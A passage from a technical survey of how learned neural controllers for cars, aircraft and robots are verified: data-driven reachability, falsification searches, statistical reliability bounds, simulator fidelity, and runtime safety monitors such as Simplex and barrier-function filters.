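For nonlinear plants, the paper offers two alternatives. One assumes the plant's equations are polynomials of limited degree, and the team ran it on a two-variable example with 140 data points. The other assumes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the present state or command changes by one unit. It also requires a bound on how far any relevant state can be from the nearest data point. Alanwar and colleagues used this second method on a real model car, and the sets enclosed the car's actual path. They report these sets for predictions one step ahead, which is much easier than predicting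 a whole manoeuvre.

The algorithms also start from a range of permitted commands rather than a controller. Like a tool that bounds the network separately from the plant, they don't account for the fact that the command always opposes the error, so the sets they compute can grow even when the loop is stable. To verify a learned controller, engineers have to combine the set of plants derived from data with the kind of network analysis that model-based tools use.

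Recent papers improve parts of this method. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) chooses the inputs for the experiments. A larger input can narrow the set of possible plants a lot. If the engineer in the first example commands u = 10 and the plant ends at 10.0, then b lies between 0.99 and 1.01, but she has to assume that the plant is linear for commands up to 10. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) covers linear and polynomial plants and tightens the sets as new data arrive. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) relaxes the assumption that the plant stays the same by updating the set of possible plants during operation. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) adds variables to the description of a nonlinear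 plant to make its behaviour closer to linear, but still assumes a Lipschitz constant and bounded noise.

### Dropping the noise bound and the smoothness assumption

A valid bound on the disturbance may not be known, and for some kinds of noise none exists. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, use neither this bound nor a Lipschitz constant. They fit a linear model to one set of recorded runs, then use it to predict a second set from their starting states and commands. They scale the prediction errors so that different variables and times are comparable, and record the largest error in each run. With 100 runs in the second set, they take the second-largest of these recorded errors and widen the model's reachable sets by that amount.

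The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence in the calibration, a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the sets at every step. This requires at least 59 calibration runs, which can be of any length. The new run must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so its starting state and commands must arise in the same way.

On the five-variable plant from 2021, the new sets were much smaller over five steps than those of the older method, even though the older method was given the true noise bound. In the original test, where the disturbance pushed all five variables together, the older sets had 2.6 times the volume of the new ones. With a larger disturbance that affected each variable independently, the older sets had 47 million times the volume, or about 34 times the width in each dimension. The older method multiplies an already enlarged set by a whole range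 of matrices at every step, and more data hardly helped. The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the older sets have to contain every possible run, while the new ones may miss one in twenty.

For verifying controllers, the restriction to one distribution matters more than the size of the sets. Engineers often record the data before designing the controller, and a controller that pushes the plant to its limits visits states that were rare in the recordings. Huang and colleagues tested this by changing both the starting states and the commands. The sets from two simpler methods, which calibrate on the states themselves, were supposed to contain at least 95% of runs but contained 67% and 11%. The new method's sets still contained nearly all runs, because its errors come mainly from the noise, which had not changed. This result is experimental, however, and the theorem extends to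 a new controller only if someone can bound the error of the fitted model. The team leaves finding such a bound from data to future work.

They also tested a two-variable nonlinear plant that has no Lipschitz constant, with starting states drawn from the same distribution as the data, and more than 99.9% of runs stayed inside the sets. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to learn which states occur at each time. They report that, for an oscillator, a quadrotor moving in a plane and a reaction-diffusion system with many state variables, the sets missed no more states than the guarantee allows.

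These methods give guarantees from finite data without assuming smoothness. They instead rely on an assumption about sampling, and their guarantees cover most runs rather than all of them. By the formula that gives 59 runs for a 5% failure rate, a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs.

### Certificates learned from samples

Tuncali and colleagues used simulations to propose a barrier certificate, then used a solver to check it against the plant's equations. The solver can't be used for this check if the plant is a black box, meaning that engineers can run it but have no equations for it. The engineers then need another way to extend the check from the sampled states to the states in between.

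For example, suppose an error x within 1 must stay within 1, and there are no disturbances. The certificate is B(x) = |x| − 1, which must not become positive at the next step. Engineers run the closed loop for one step from x = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The error halves each time, so its magnitude after the step is at most 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. These samples alone do not prove the requirement, because a plant that also jumps from 0.25 to 100 would give the same data.

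A Lipschitz constant for the closed loop can rule this out. Every state is within 0.25 of a sample, so with a constant of 1, the next error differs from a recorded one by at most 0.25. The next error is therefore at most 0.75, and the certificate is valid for every state in the range. With a constant of 5, the difference could be 1.25, and the proof fails. The engineers would then need samples 0.2 apart, which means 11 samples for this plant and far more for one with several state variables.

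A learned certificate replaces |x| − 1 with a neural network, which engineers train until the conditions hold with a sufficient margin at every sample. They can use the network's weights to bound how fast it varies, but they can't inspect the plant in this way. Alanwar and colleagues suggest estimating the plant's Lipschitz constant from the steepest change between any two data points, if the data are evenly spread. In the example this gives 0.5, even for the plant that jumps to 100. The steepest recorded change can never exceed the true constant, so any error makes the estimate too low, which is unsafe.

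Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, return to fitting a model of the plant to recorded data, and then train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together. The conditions on the two networks include an allowance for error in the fitted model. Because the method produces equations, a solver can check the result, and a separate analysis covers the region close to the desired state. The proof holds for the real plant if the allowance is large enough to cover the model's error, so the difficulty is again in bounding that error.

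### Discarding controllers that the data contradict

Unfalsified control makes the weakest assumptions of these methods, because it only rules out bad controllers. Engineers start with a list of candidate controllers and some data, recorded under any controller or none. If the data show that a candidate breaks the requirement, they discard it without running it.

For example, suppose each candidate steers x to a target r with the command u = k(r − x), and the distance to the target must shrink at every step. The recording contains one step, in which x = 0 and u = 1 led to x = 5. The candidate with k = 0.5 would have given the same command if the target had been 2. The plant would then have moved from 0 to 5, and its distance to the target would have grown from 2 to 3, so the data rule out this candidate. The candidate with k = 0.2 would have given the same command for a target of 5, which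 the plant reached exactly, so the data do not rule it out.

The argument didn't use a or b, and it didn't assume that the plant is linear or smooth, so the method can reject controllers without a plant model, as claimed. But a surviving controller has only been consistent with the data so far, and the next measurement may rule it out. If engineers let a computer switch to a surviving candidate whenever the data contradict the current one, the plant has to withstand each failure that rules a controller out. Switching can only succeed if at least one candidate on the list works, which is an assumption about the plant. The method also requires finding the target that would have caused a given command, and for a neural network there may be several such targets or none.

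### How much of a model is left

Schoellig and colleagues compare ten families of learning-based control by the prior knowledge they need and the guarantees they give. For model-free reinforcement learning, they list the knowledge needed as "no knowledge of the dynamics" and the guarantees as "none intrinsic". All the methods that derive stability or safety from plant data also rely on something else, such as linearity, a set of basis functions, a kernel or a learned model of the dynamics.

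Any guarantee that covers every state requires an assumption about how the plant behaves between samples, because a finite recording fits infinitely many plants, and some of them behave badly at a state that nobody sampled. The assumption might be that the plant is linear with disturbances of at most 0.1, or that it changes by at most 5 per unit. Either one is a weak model of the plant, because a great many plants satisfy it, but a proof that relies on it can be wrong if the assumption is false.

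Advocates of data-driven methods can reasonably answer that a weak model is much easier to justify than a full one. Even if nobody has modelled a furnace, the burner's maximum output limits how fast the temperature can rise. This argument is good for plants that respond gradually, but weaker where behaviour changes abruptly, as when a wing stalls, a robot's foot hits the ground or a plasma tears. In those cases, there may be no valid Lipschitz constant, or it may be so large that the data prove nothing. People turn to learned controllers for some of these plants.

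Alanwar and colleagues note that, for nonlinear plants in general, the method also needs data from all the regions that matter to the analysis. For a safety proof, these may include states close to the unsafe ones, and collecting data there means operating a real aircraft or furnace close to an accident. Engineers can collect such data safely in a simulator, but the proof then applies to the simulator rather than the real plant.

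## What simulation and statistical testing can show

When a simulator is too large for a proof, engineers can still run it as often as their computers allow, either to look for a failure or to estimate how often failures happen. As with proofs from simulated data, the results are about the simulated plant.

### Searching for a run that breaks a requirement

Falsification is an automated search for a simulated run that breaks a requirement. A pass or fail result alone gives no guidance on where to search next, so falsification tools score each run by how far it was from breaking the requirement and look for the lowest score.

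*Benchmarks*, a web page that describes neural controllers for four plants, includes the same car-following gap requirement that the proof tools checked, but over 50 seconds instead of five. The score at any moment is the actual gap minus the required one (10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel), so a gap of 45 metres at 20 m/s scores 45 − 38 = 7. The run's score is the lowest of these values, and a negative score means that the run broke the requirement. If a requirement says that something must happen eventually, the tool instead takes the highest value over time, and if two conditions must both hold, it takes the lower of their scores.

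*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a car with an automatic transmission that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search chooses ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, and the tool interpolates between them to get the driver's inputs. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds and scores 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which scores −0.2 and is a counterexample.

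A score can also be uninformative. A requirement about which gear the car is in may give the same score for almost every input, so the score can't guide the search. If a requirement combines engine speed in thousands with road speed in tens, the engine speed can hide changes in the road speed.

Most tools treat the simulator as a black box, but some use the plant's equations. *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) describes a search that starts from a random state and finds the moment when the vehicle comes closest to leaving its permitted region. The search then calculates backwards how to change the starting state so that the vehicle moves further out at that moment, and repeats. It found violations that many random samples had missed.

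The team also used the search for training. They trained a network to imitate a model predictive controller, searched for violations, and added the correct commands for the failing states to the training data. In 44 of 50 cases, this produced a network in which the search found no violation within its budget. Because these networks were trained to pass this particular search, a different search would test them better.

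Detailed simulations are slow, so much of the research aims to use fewer of them. Elimelech, Lahijanian and Kavraki (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, re-simulate only part of the trajectory for each new test. Goyal and Duggirala, in *NeuralExplorer*, train a network on a few dozen runs to predict how to shift the starting state so that a run passes near a chosen target. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, five corrections reduced the run's distance from the target to 2–13% of its original value.

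### Results on learned controllers

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) observed that most falsification research dealt with conventional controllers. The falsification category of ARCH-COMP, the competition that also compares proof tools, now includes two neural controllers. One holds a levitating magnet at a reference position. The other, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs, regulates the pressure in a steam condenser.

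*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for tools that each made ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later tried the same problems with a large language model, gpt-5-mini, which proposed one input at a time and could use at most 100 simulations. The table lists successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those attempts in brackets.

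| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | Other 2025 tools | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet settles to within 0.005 plus 3% of the reference | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | ForeSee 10 (115.1), ATheNA 10 (321.9), Ψ-TaLiRo 10 (366.9), ARIsTEO 4 (49.8) | 1 (97) |
| The same with 4% | Not run | 10 (30.9) | ForeSee 8 (237.5), three others 0 | 0 |
| Magnet overshoots and settles on a fixed schedule | Not run | 10 (192.3) | Four tools, all 0 | 10 (1.0) |
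| Condenser pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s | Not run | 10 (45.1) | Five tools, all 0 | 0 |

On the easiest requirement, random sampling did better than all the 2025 search tools except FReaK, but Ψ-TaLiRo's count is hard to compare because it searched for violations of all the magnet requirements at once. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) excludes problems that random search solves more than half the time within 75 simulations, so it would probably exclude this one.

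FReaK was the only 2025 tool to find violations of all four requirements. It fits a linear model to the runs so far, after adding variables that make the behaviour closer to linear. It then computes the model's reachable set, finds the trajectory in it with the lowest score, and tries the corresponding input on the simulator. If the simulated run doesn't violate the requirement, FReaK adds the run to its data and fits the model again. The most successful search therefore builds its own concise model of the closed loop. This model can be crude, because its errors only lead to extra simulations.

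The language model broke 14 of the competition's 21 requirements using no more simulations than the best 2025 tool. It did best where names such as "throttle" and "speed" indicated what to try, and it mostly failed on the learned controllers. Understanding the requirement can't explain its success on the magnet's fixed schedule, because a smaller language model also succeeded there on the first simulation every time, even when it received only numbered inputs, without the requirement or any names. An obvious first guess may break the requirement, or the set-up may have differed from the one in the competition.

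The averages also make these comparisons look more precise than they are. Ten successes in ten attempts only show, with 95% confidence, that a tool succeeds at least 74% of the time. Simulation counts also leave out running time and training. On the transmission problems, gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds per step. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that the most successful tool of 2019 needed a single simulation on some problems, but only after training.

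### When the search finds nothing

Five tools found no violation on the steam condenser in fifty attempts, which used up to 75,000 simulations in total. An engineer with only those tools might have concluded that the controller was safe. FReaK found a violation in every attempt, after 45 simulations on average.

According to the *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), none of the tools with results for the magnet's fixed schedule found a violation that year. The problem was the same as in 2025, when FReaK found a violation in ten out of ten attempts, but FReaK didn't take part in 2026.

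A failed search shows that one method, with one budget, found no failures among the inputs it was allowed to try. It doesn't rule out failures at inputs between those tested, for the same reason that recorded data can't cover unsampled states without an assumption about the plant. Ψ-TaLiRo's Part-X option estimates the probability that failures remain by dividing the inputs into regions and modeling the score in each with Gaussian processes. This requires the weak assumption that the closed loop's score changes continuously within small regions.

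Engineers also can't treat the runs from a failed search as random trials. The search chose them for their low scores, so the fraction that fail doesn't estimate how often the controller would fail in use.

### A fault in a neural flight controller

Most falsification benchmarks have known violations. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) looked for faults that nobody had planted. At NASA's Ames Research Center, they tested a 2001 Simulink model of an adaptive controller from NASA's F-15 programme. The adaptive controller uses learning networks to adjust a conventional controller's commands.

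The team had no requirements document, so they wrote their own list of alarming behaviour. It included a roll rate above 200 degrees per second and any output that was infinite or "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero.

They varied eight settings of the conventional controller and three learning rates of the networks, and divided the range of each into five bins. Trying every combination of bins would have taken almost 49 million runs, so they chose 487 runs that included every combination for any three of the eleven parameters, assuming that a failure usually depends on only a few of them at once. Each run simulated ten seconds of flight in which the pilot moved the controls in all three axes.

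Slightly over half the runs produced NaN. A machine-learning program then looked for settings that made this more likely, and found that fewer than 10% of the runs succeeded when a gain in the roll controller was between 0.54 and 0.60. But nearly half the runs outside this range failed too, so the gain wasn't the cause.

The team also tried a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states of software, on the C++ code generated from the Simulink model. The checker ran out of memory during the first pass through the control loop, while the networks were learning. When the team removed the networks and repeated the 487 runs, the NaN results disappeared. This result and the roll gain suggested that the problem was in the network that adjusts the roll command. The team recorded that network's inputs and outputs and found a time step where every input was an ordinary number but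 the output was NaN.

That part of the code was small enough for the model checker to analyze. Starting from the recorded inputs, the model checker showed that the code passed a value to an exponential function without checking how large it was. The exponential of 710 is already too large for a standard double-precision number, and further arithmetic with the resulting infinity can give NaN. Limiting the value before the exponential removed the NaN results.

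Thompson and colleagues didn't determine whether the fault was in the design or the programming, and the model was research code that no aircraft flew. The result is still a strong argument for this kind of testing, since a controller that outputs NaN is faulty on any aircraft. The simulated aircraft only had to produce inputs that exposed the fault, so its accuracy mattered less than usual. To show that the corrected controller flies safely, the team would need an accurate simulated aircraft. Even then, they write that simulation "cannot guarantee that the system is safe".

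### How much failure-free running is enough

Random trials can support a claim about how often a controller fails. Suppose it completes n independent trials without failing, and each has the same unknown probability p of failure. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one of the trials had failed, the bound would be about 4.7/3,000, or 1.6 in 1,000.

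For continuous operation at a constant failure rate, the same calculation gives an upper bound on that rate of 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Demonstrating the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours therefore takes about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night.

When the target failure rate is this low, doubts about the simulator matter far more than the number of simulated runs. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours in about four months, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulated aircraft. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out something that makes the real aircraft fail every 1,000 hours. That possibility alone adds one in a million per hour to the expected failure rate, a thousand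 times the target.

The trials also have to represent real use. Three billion simulated hours in calm air provide little evidence of how the controller will perform in storms. Retraining produces a different controller, so the earlier hours don't count unless someone can show that they still apply.

### The 1993 arguments

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not establish such low failure rates for software. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered three ways to establish them. The first is to test the finished system, which takes far too long. The second is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, which also requires too much testing. The third is redundancy, in which separate teams write several versions of the program.

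Using two redundant versions reduces the testing needed only if they fail independently. If they do, and each fails in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Testing one version to a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 34 years of operation, which several test rigs could share. However, the programmers may have made similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs. To rule this out, engineers would have to measure how often both versions fail together, which again takes billions of hours. Two networks trained in the same simulator would be even less likely to fail independently, because both would have learned from its errors.

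Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with the test results. If an assessor starts with no particular view of the failure rate, then after t failure-free hours the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for a million. An assessor who is reasonably confident of a million hours after such a short test must have been nearly that confident beforehand.

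### Replies from prior evidence, rare-event simulation and fleets

One reply is that assessors usually know something about the software before testing it. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, start from a probability that the software has no faults. If this probability is 90%, then after about 40 million failure-free hours the probability of a failure in the next hour is below one in a billion, even under the worst possible assumption about the failure rate if the software does have faults. Without the prior belief, Littlewood and Strigini's formula requires a billion hours.

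This is a large reduction, but someone has to justify the 90%. For conventional software, the evidence might be a proof or a careful development process. For a learned controller, it could be a proof against a plant model, but then the figure can't exceed the engineer's confidence in that model.

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs instead. The X-59 team did this by sampling extreme conditions more often and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Another method, splitting, breaks a rare failure into more common steps. Suppose a collision happens only after the gap between two cars has shrunk through nine levels, and one run in ten that reaches a level goes on to reach the next. The probability of a collision is then one in a billion. Engineers can estimate each step from 1,000 runs that restart at the previous level. In the ideal case, these 9,000 short runs give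 a standard error of about 28% of the estimated probability. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision.

Practical gains can be much smaller. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports a method that evaluated a self-driving system on a simulated highway 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling. These methods can also miss failures that give no warning. The exponential in the NASA controller could produce NaN while the aircraft was still flying normally, so levels based on the aircraft's motion might not steer the simulation toward that failure.

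Real operating hours from large fleets help most when the safety target is less strict. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years, and a fleet of several thousand could drive that far in months. By contrast, 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 800 years to reach three billion hours. In both cases, much of the evidence comes only after the public is using the system.

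### How far to trust the simulator

The most direct way to measure the sim-to-real gap is to record the commands and motion of the real plant, give the simulator the same commands, and compare its motion with the recording. This checks the simulator only on the recorded manoeuvres, and its small errors can grow once the controller reacts to them.

Engineers can also test whether a simulator predicts which controllers will do well in the real world. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran learned navigation controllers on a robot in a real room and in a 3D scan of the same room. The correlation between real and simulated success was 0.18. In the simulator, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the controllers had learned to use this as a shortcut. Learned controllers are especially prone to this because training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including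 exploiting its errors. Changing the simulator's settings, including turning off the sliding, raised the correlation to 0.844. The team chose the new settings to fit these controllers, so the correlation could be lower for others.

A common remedy, which the TCV team also used, is to vary the simulator's parameters during training. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a controller for a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, such as masses and friction. The controller succeeded in 89% of 28 trials on the real arm, whereas one trained without the variation never succeeded.

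However, varying parameters only covers plants that the simulator's equations can describe. In the one-variable plant with a = 1, the network u = −0.5x is stable for every b from 0.5 to 3.5, so it would pass every test in a simulator that varies b over that range. Suppose that the real plant has b = 3, well inside the range, but that each command arrives one step late. The loop is then

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.5 x(t−1).

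If the error has been 1 for two steps, its next values are −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.6, and the swings keep growing. The simulator cannot reproduce this sequence with any value of b, because its equations have no delay. Training also did not include the minimum beam power that caused one of the DIII-D tearing controllers to fail.

The controller's measurements can also differ from those in training. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, cites several studies in which small uncertainties that were absent during training made learned controllers perform much worse. He describes a way to choose actions by their worst outcome over a range of measurement errors, but the engineer has to supply the range.

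The most relevant test of a simulator used for safety is whether its failures match real ones. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) searched a simulator for situations in which a self-driving car came too close to a pedestrian. They then repeated some of the safe and unsafe cases on a test track with a real car and a dummy. On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

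There were few track tests, so the percentages are rough. More than half the predicted failures were real, which suggests that falsification is a good way to choose what to test on a real vehicle. About one in fifteen simulated passes was wrong. This is more worrying, because engineers can check a predicted failure on a track but have far too many simulated passes to check them all.

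## Monitors and backup controllers during operation

Engineers can't repeat every simulated pass on a test track, but they can keep checking the controller once it is in use. In this approach, called runtime assurance, they verify a small system around the learned controller that overrides its commands when they become dangerous, and leave the controller itself unverified. Xiang and colleagues think it unrealistic that anyone will ever verify every part of an autonomous system, and list runtime monitoring among the most promising alternatives. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats it as a practical complement to verification.

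### The Simplex design

The best-known design is Simplex, which researchers first developed for testing new controllers safely and upgrading control software while it ran. It has four parts:

1. The learned controller normally runs the plant.
2. A backup controller, simple enough to verify, keeps the plant safe but may do little else well.
3. A monitor measures the plant's state and predicts where the learned controller's next command would take it.
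4. A switching rule decides which controller's command reaches the actuators.

The switching rule relies on the idea of a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup controller could take over from it and keep the plant in safe, recoverable states from then on. A car heading for a wall 10 metres away at 20 m/s is still undamaged, but its state is not recoverable because it cannot brake in time.

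The learned controller controls the plant as long as its next command leads to a recoverable state. Otherwise the backup takes over from the current state, which is still recoverable. A plant that starts in a recoverable state therefore never leaves the recoverable set. This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing the proof.

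### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup controller brakes fully at 5 m/s². A car at speed v that brakes at b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which here is 400/10 = 40 metres. The monitor must switch to the backup before the gap falls to 40 metres.

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the exact condition for a monitor that checks every T seconds. The learned controller may accelerate only if the car could still stop after a whole period at its greatest acceleration A:

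gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

With T = 0.1 seconds and A = 2 m/s², the gap must exceed 42.8 metres. The monitor needs a true lower bound on braking but not a full vehicle model, because the condition contains nothing about the engine, the steering or the network.

If ice cuts braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumes 5 m/s² and brakes at 40 metres lets the car hit the obstacle at 15.5 m/s, more than three quarters of its original speed. Engineers give up more performance when they know less about the road. They could have the monitor always assume ice, but then the car would have to keep a 100-metre gap even on a dry road, or slow to 12.6 m/s when the gap is 40 metres.

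### Filters that correct single commands

Simplex hands over control completely, while an action filter changes only the unsafe commands. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a filter called a shield, which a program generates from a formal requirement. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct a chosen action that would break the requirement. For the gearbox in van Wesel and Goodloe's report, a shield against shifting down in first gear would need no plant model, but a shield against exceeding 6,000 rpm would need one.

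Control barrier functions do the same for continuous commands such as acceleration. They resemble barrier certificates, except that the command is left open and any command that meets the condition is allowed. The function h is positive at safe states, and the filter requires h' ≥ −αh, so h can fall only slowly as it nears zero and never becomes negative. For the car, take h = gap − v²/(2b). If u is the commanded acceleration, then

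h' = −v − vu/b.

With α = 1 per second, the condition becomes u ≤ b(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s on a dry road, the filter prevents acceleration once the gap shrinks to 60 metres, requires braking at 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres, and requires full braking at 40 metres. If the learned controller already brakes this hard, the filter doesn't change its commands. The filter uses the same b as the Simplex monitor, so it fails on ice in the same way.

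*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier-function filter that flew in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. A jet can't stop in the air, so the backup was a level 180-degree turn. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed and φ is the bank angle. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, which plays the same role as the car's braking distance.

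The filter continually simulated the turn from the aircraft's present state and set h to the smallest margin along it. It then blended the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

λ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit. The team reports success in all 14 tests, in which a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-forces. In the team's model, g-forces never overshoot the command, so capping the command at 4 g should have been enough. The real aircraft exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g, which was harmless but impossible according to the model.

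### Checking the model during operation

ModelPlex is a method for detecting such mismatches while the plant is running. Engineers first prove a model of the controller and plant safe in differential dynamic logic, which Teuber and colleagues also used for their car-following proof. ModelPlex then derives two formulas from the model:

- The controller monitor checks whether the proposed command is one that the proof allows. For the car, this is either full braking or an acceleration that meets the condition above.
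- The model monitor checks whether the plant's measured change since the last check is one that the model allows.

According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ModelPlex monitors, unlike ordinary Simplex monitors, come with a correctness proof and cover the whole model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies ModelPlex to a set of rules for self-driving cars, explains that the theorem proving happens in advance, so the vehicle's computer only has to put measurements into a formula.

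A model monitor can expose a false assumption only when the plant does something that depends on it. Suppose that, in the model, full braking slows a car by 4 to 6 m/s². After 0.1 seconds of braking from 20 m/s, the speed should be between 19.4 and 19.6 m/s. On ice it is 19.8 m/s, so the model monitor reports a mismatch. But the controller monitor was designed for braking of at least 4 m/s², so braking began only when the obstacle was about 50 metres away, and the car still hits it at about 14 m/s. The model monitor could not have given an earlier warning, because a car cruising on ice moves just as it does on a dry road.

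One response to a mismatch, described by Fulton and Platzer, is to lift the restrictions on the learner, since the proof no longer applies, and reward it for returning to behaviour that fits the model. This worked quickly in experiments, but it carries no guarantee. They also describe keeping several models and enforcing the monitors of every model that the data haven't ruled out. With a dry-road model and an ice model, the car would keep the 100-metre gap until hard braking had ruled out ice. In an interview by Creighton (2018), *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, Platzer supports using several models in traffic because nobody can tell whether the driver ahead is in a hurry or looking for a parking spot.

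*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) measured how often such monitors raise alarms. In a driving simulator, hand-written controllers and amateur human drivers followed a route with speed limits. The controller monitor rejected 0.1% to 4.7% of decisions. The model monitor detected a mismatch between the model and the simulated motion 4% to 66% of the time, with the highest rate on the fastest course. There were no safety violations, so most of these alarms were probably false as warnings of danger. But the mismatches were real, because the model's idealised motion is simpler than the simulator's physics. The proof therefore didn't apply for most of the drive on the fastest course. Allowing a larger deviation from the path would reduce the alarms but weaken the guarantee.

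### Simulated results with and without a filter

Filters have greatly reduced violations by learned controllers in simulation. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving controller caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four traffic scenarios, and none with the filter. Each scenario had five runs of 30 seconds, so the collision-free result covers only ten minutes of driving.

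The filter in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a plant model learned from data. A controller balancing a pole on a cart broke its limits in 23% of time steps without the filter and in none with it, and its score hardly changed (88.5 and 88.6). Penalising violations during training instead left the violation rate at 22% and lowered the average score to 54. Across the environments tested, the learned model's prediction error was the main predictor of how well the filter worked.

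Researchers also measure how much a filter changes the controller's actions. In a simulated driving task in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the controller avoided collisions in 41% of runs without a filter. A filter using a barrier function trained to vary smoothly made corrections that were 45% smaller on average than those of a filter that intervenes only at the last moment.

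A filter that is itself a neural network, as in *FAITH* (2026), also needs verification. Controllers trained behind this filter scored 99.98% and 100% for safety in two environments, but safety fell when the filter's training data left out runs of the backup controller. *FAITH* suggests that the filter was then evaluating situations unlike those in its training data.

A controller can also come to depend on its filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) trained one controller with a filter but no penalty for unsafe commands. It performed well with the filter on and markedly worse with it off, presumably because the filter had kept it from experiencing the consequences of its mistakes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) offers a remedy: record each command that triggers the backup and use it to retrain the network during operation.

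### When the switch comes too late

Measuring, computing and moving the actuators all take time, so the monitor needs a margin. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one time step. This works only if the model gives the true maximum speed of change.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how large the margin has to be on a real wheeled robot. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of a path, with one or two verified path-following controllers as backups. The monitor predicted the robot's motion a fixed number of 0.05-second steps ahead and switched to a backup if the robot would leave the recoverable region. The researchers reversed the main controller's steering to provoke a switch. The table gives the largest distance from the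 path in metres.

| Test | 1 step ahead | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with the same equations as the proof | 0.98 | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Detailed simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | 3.28 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
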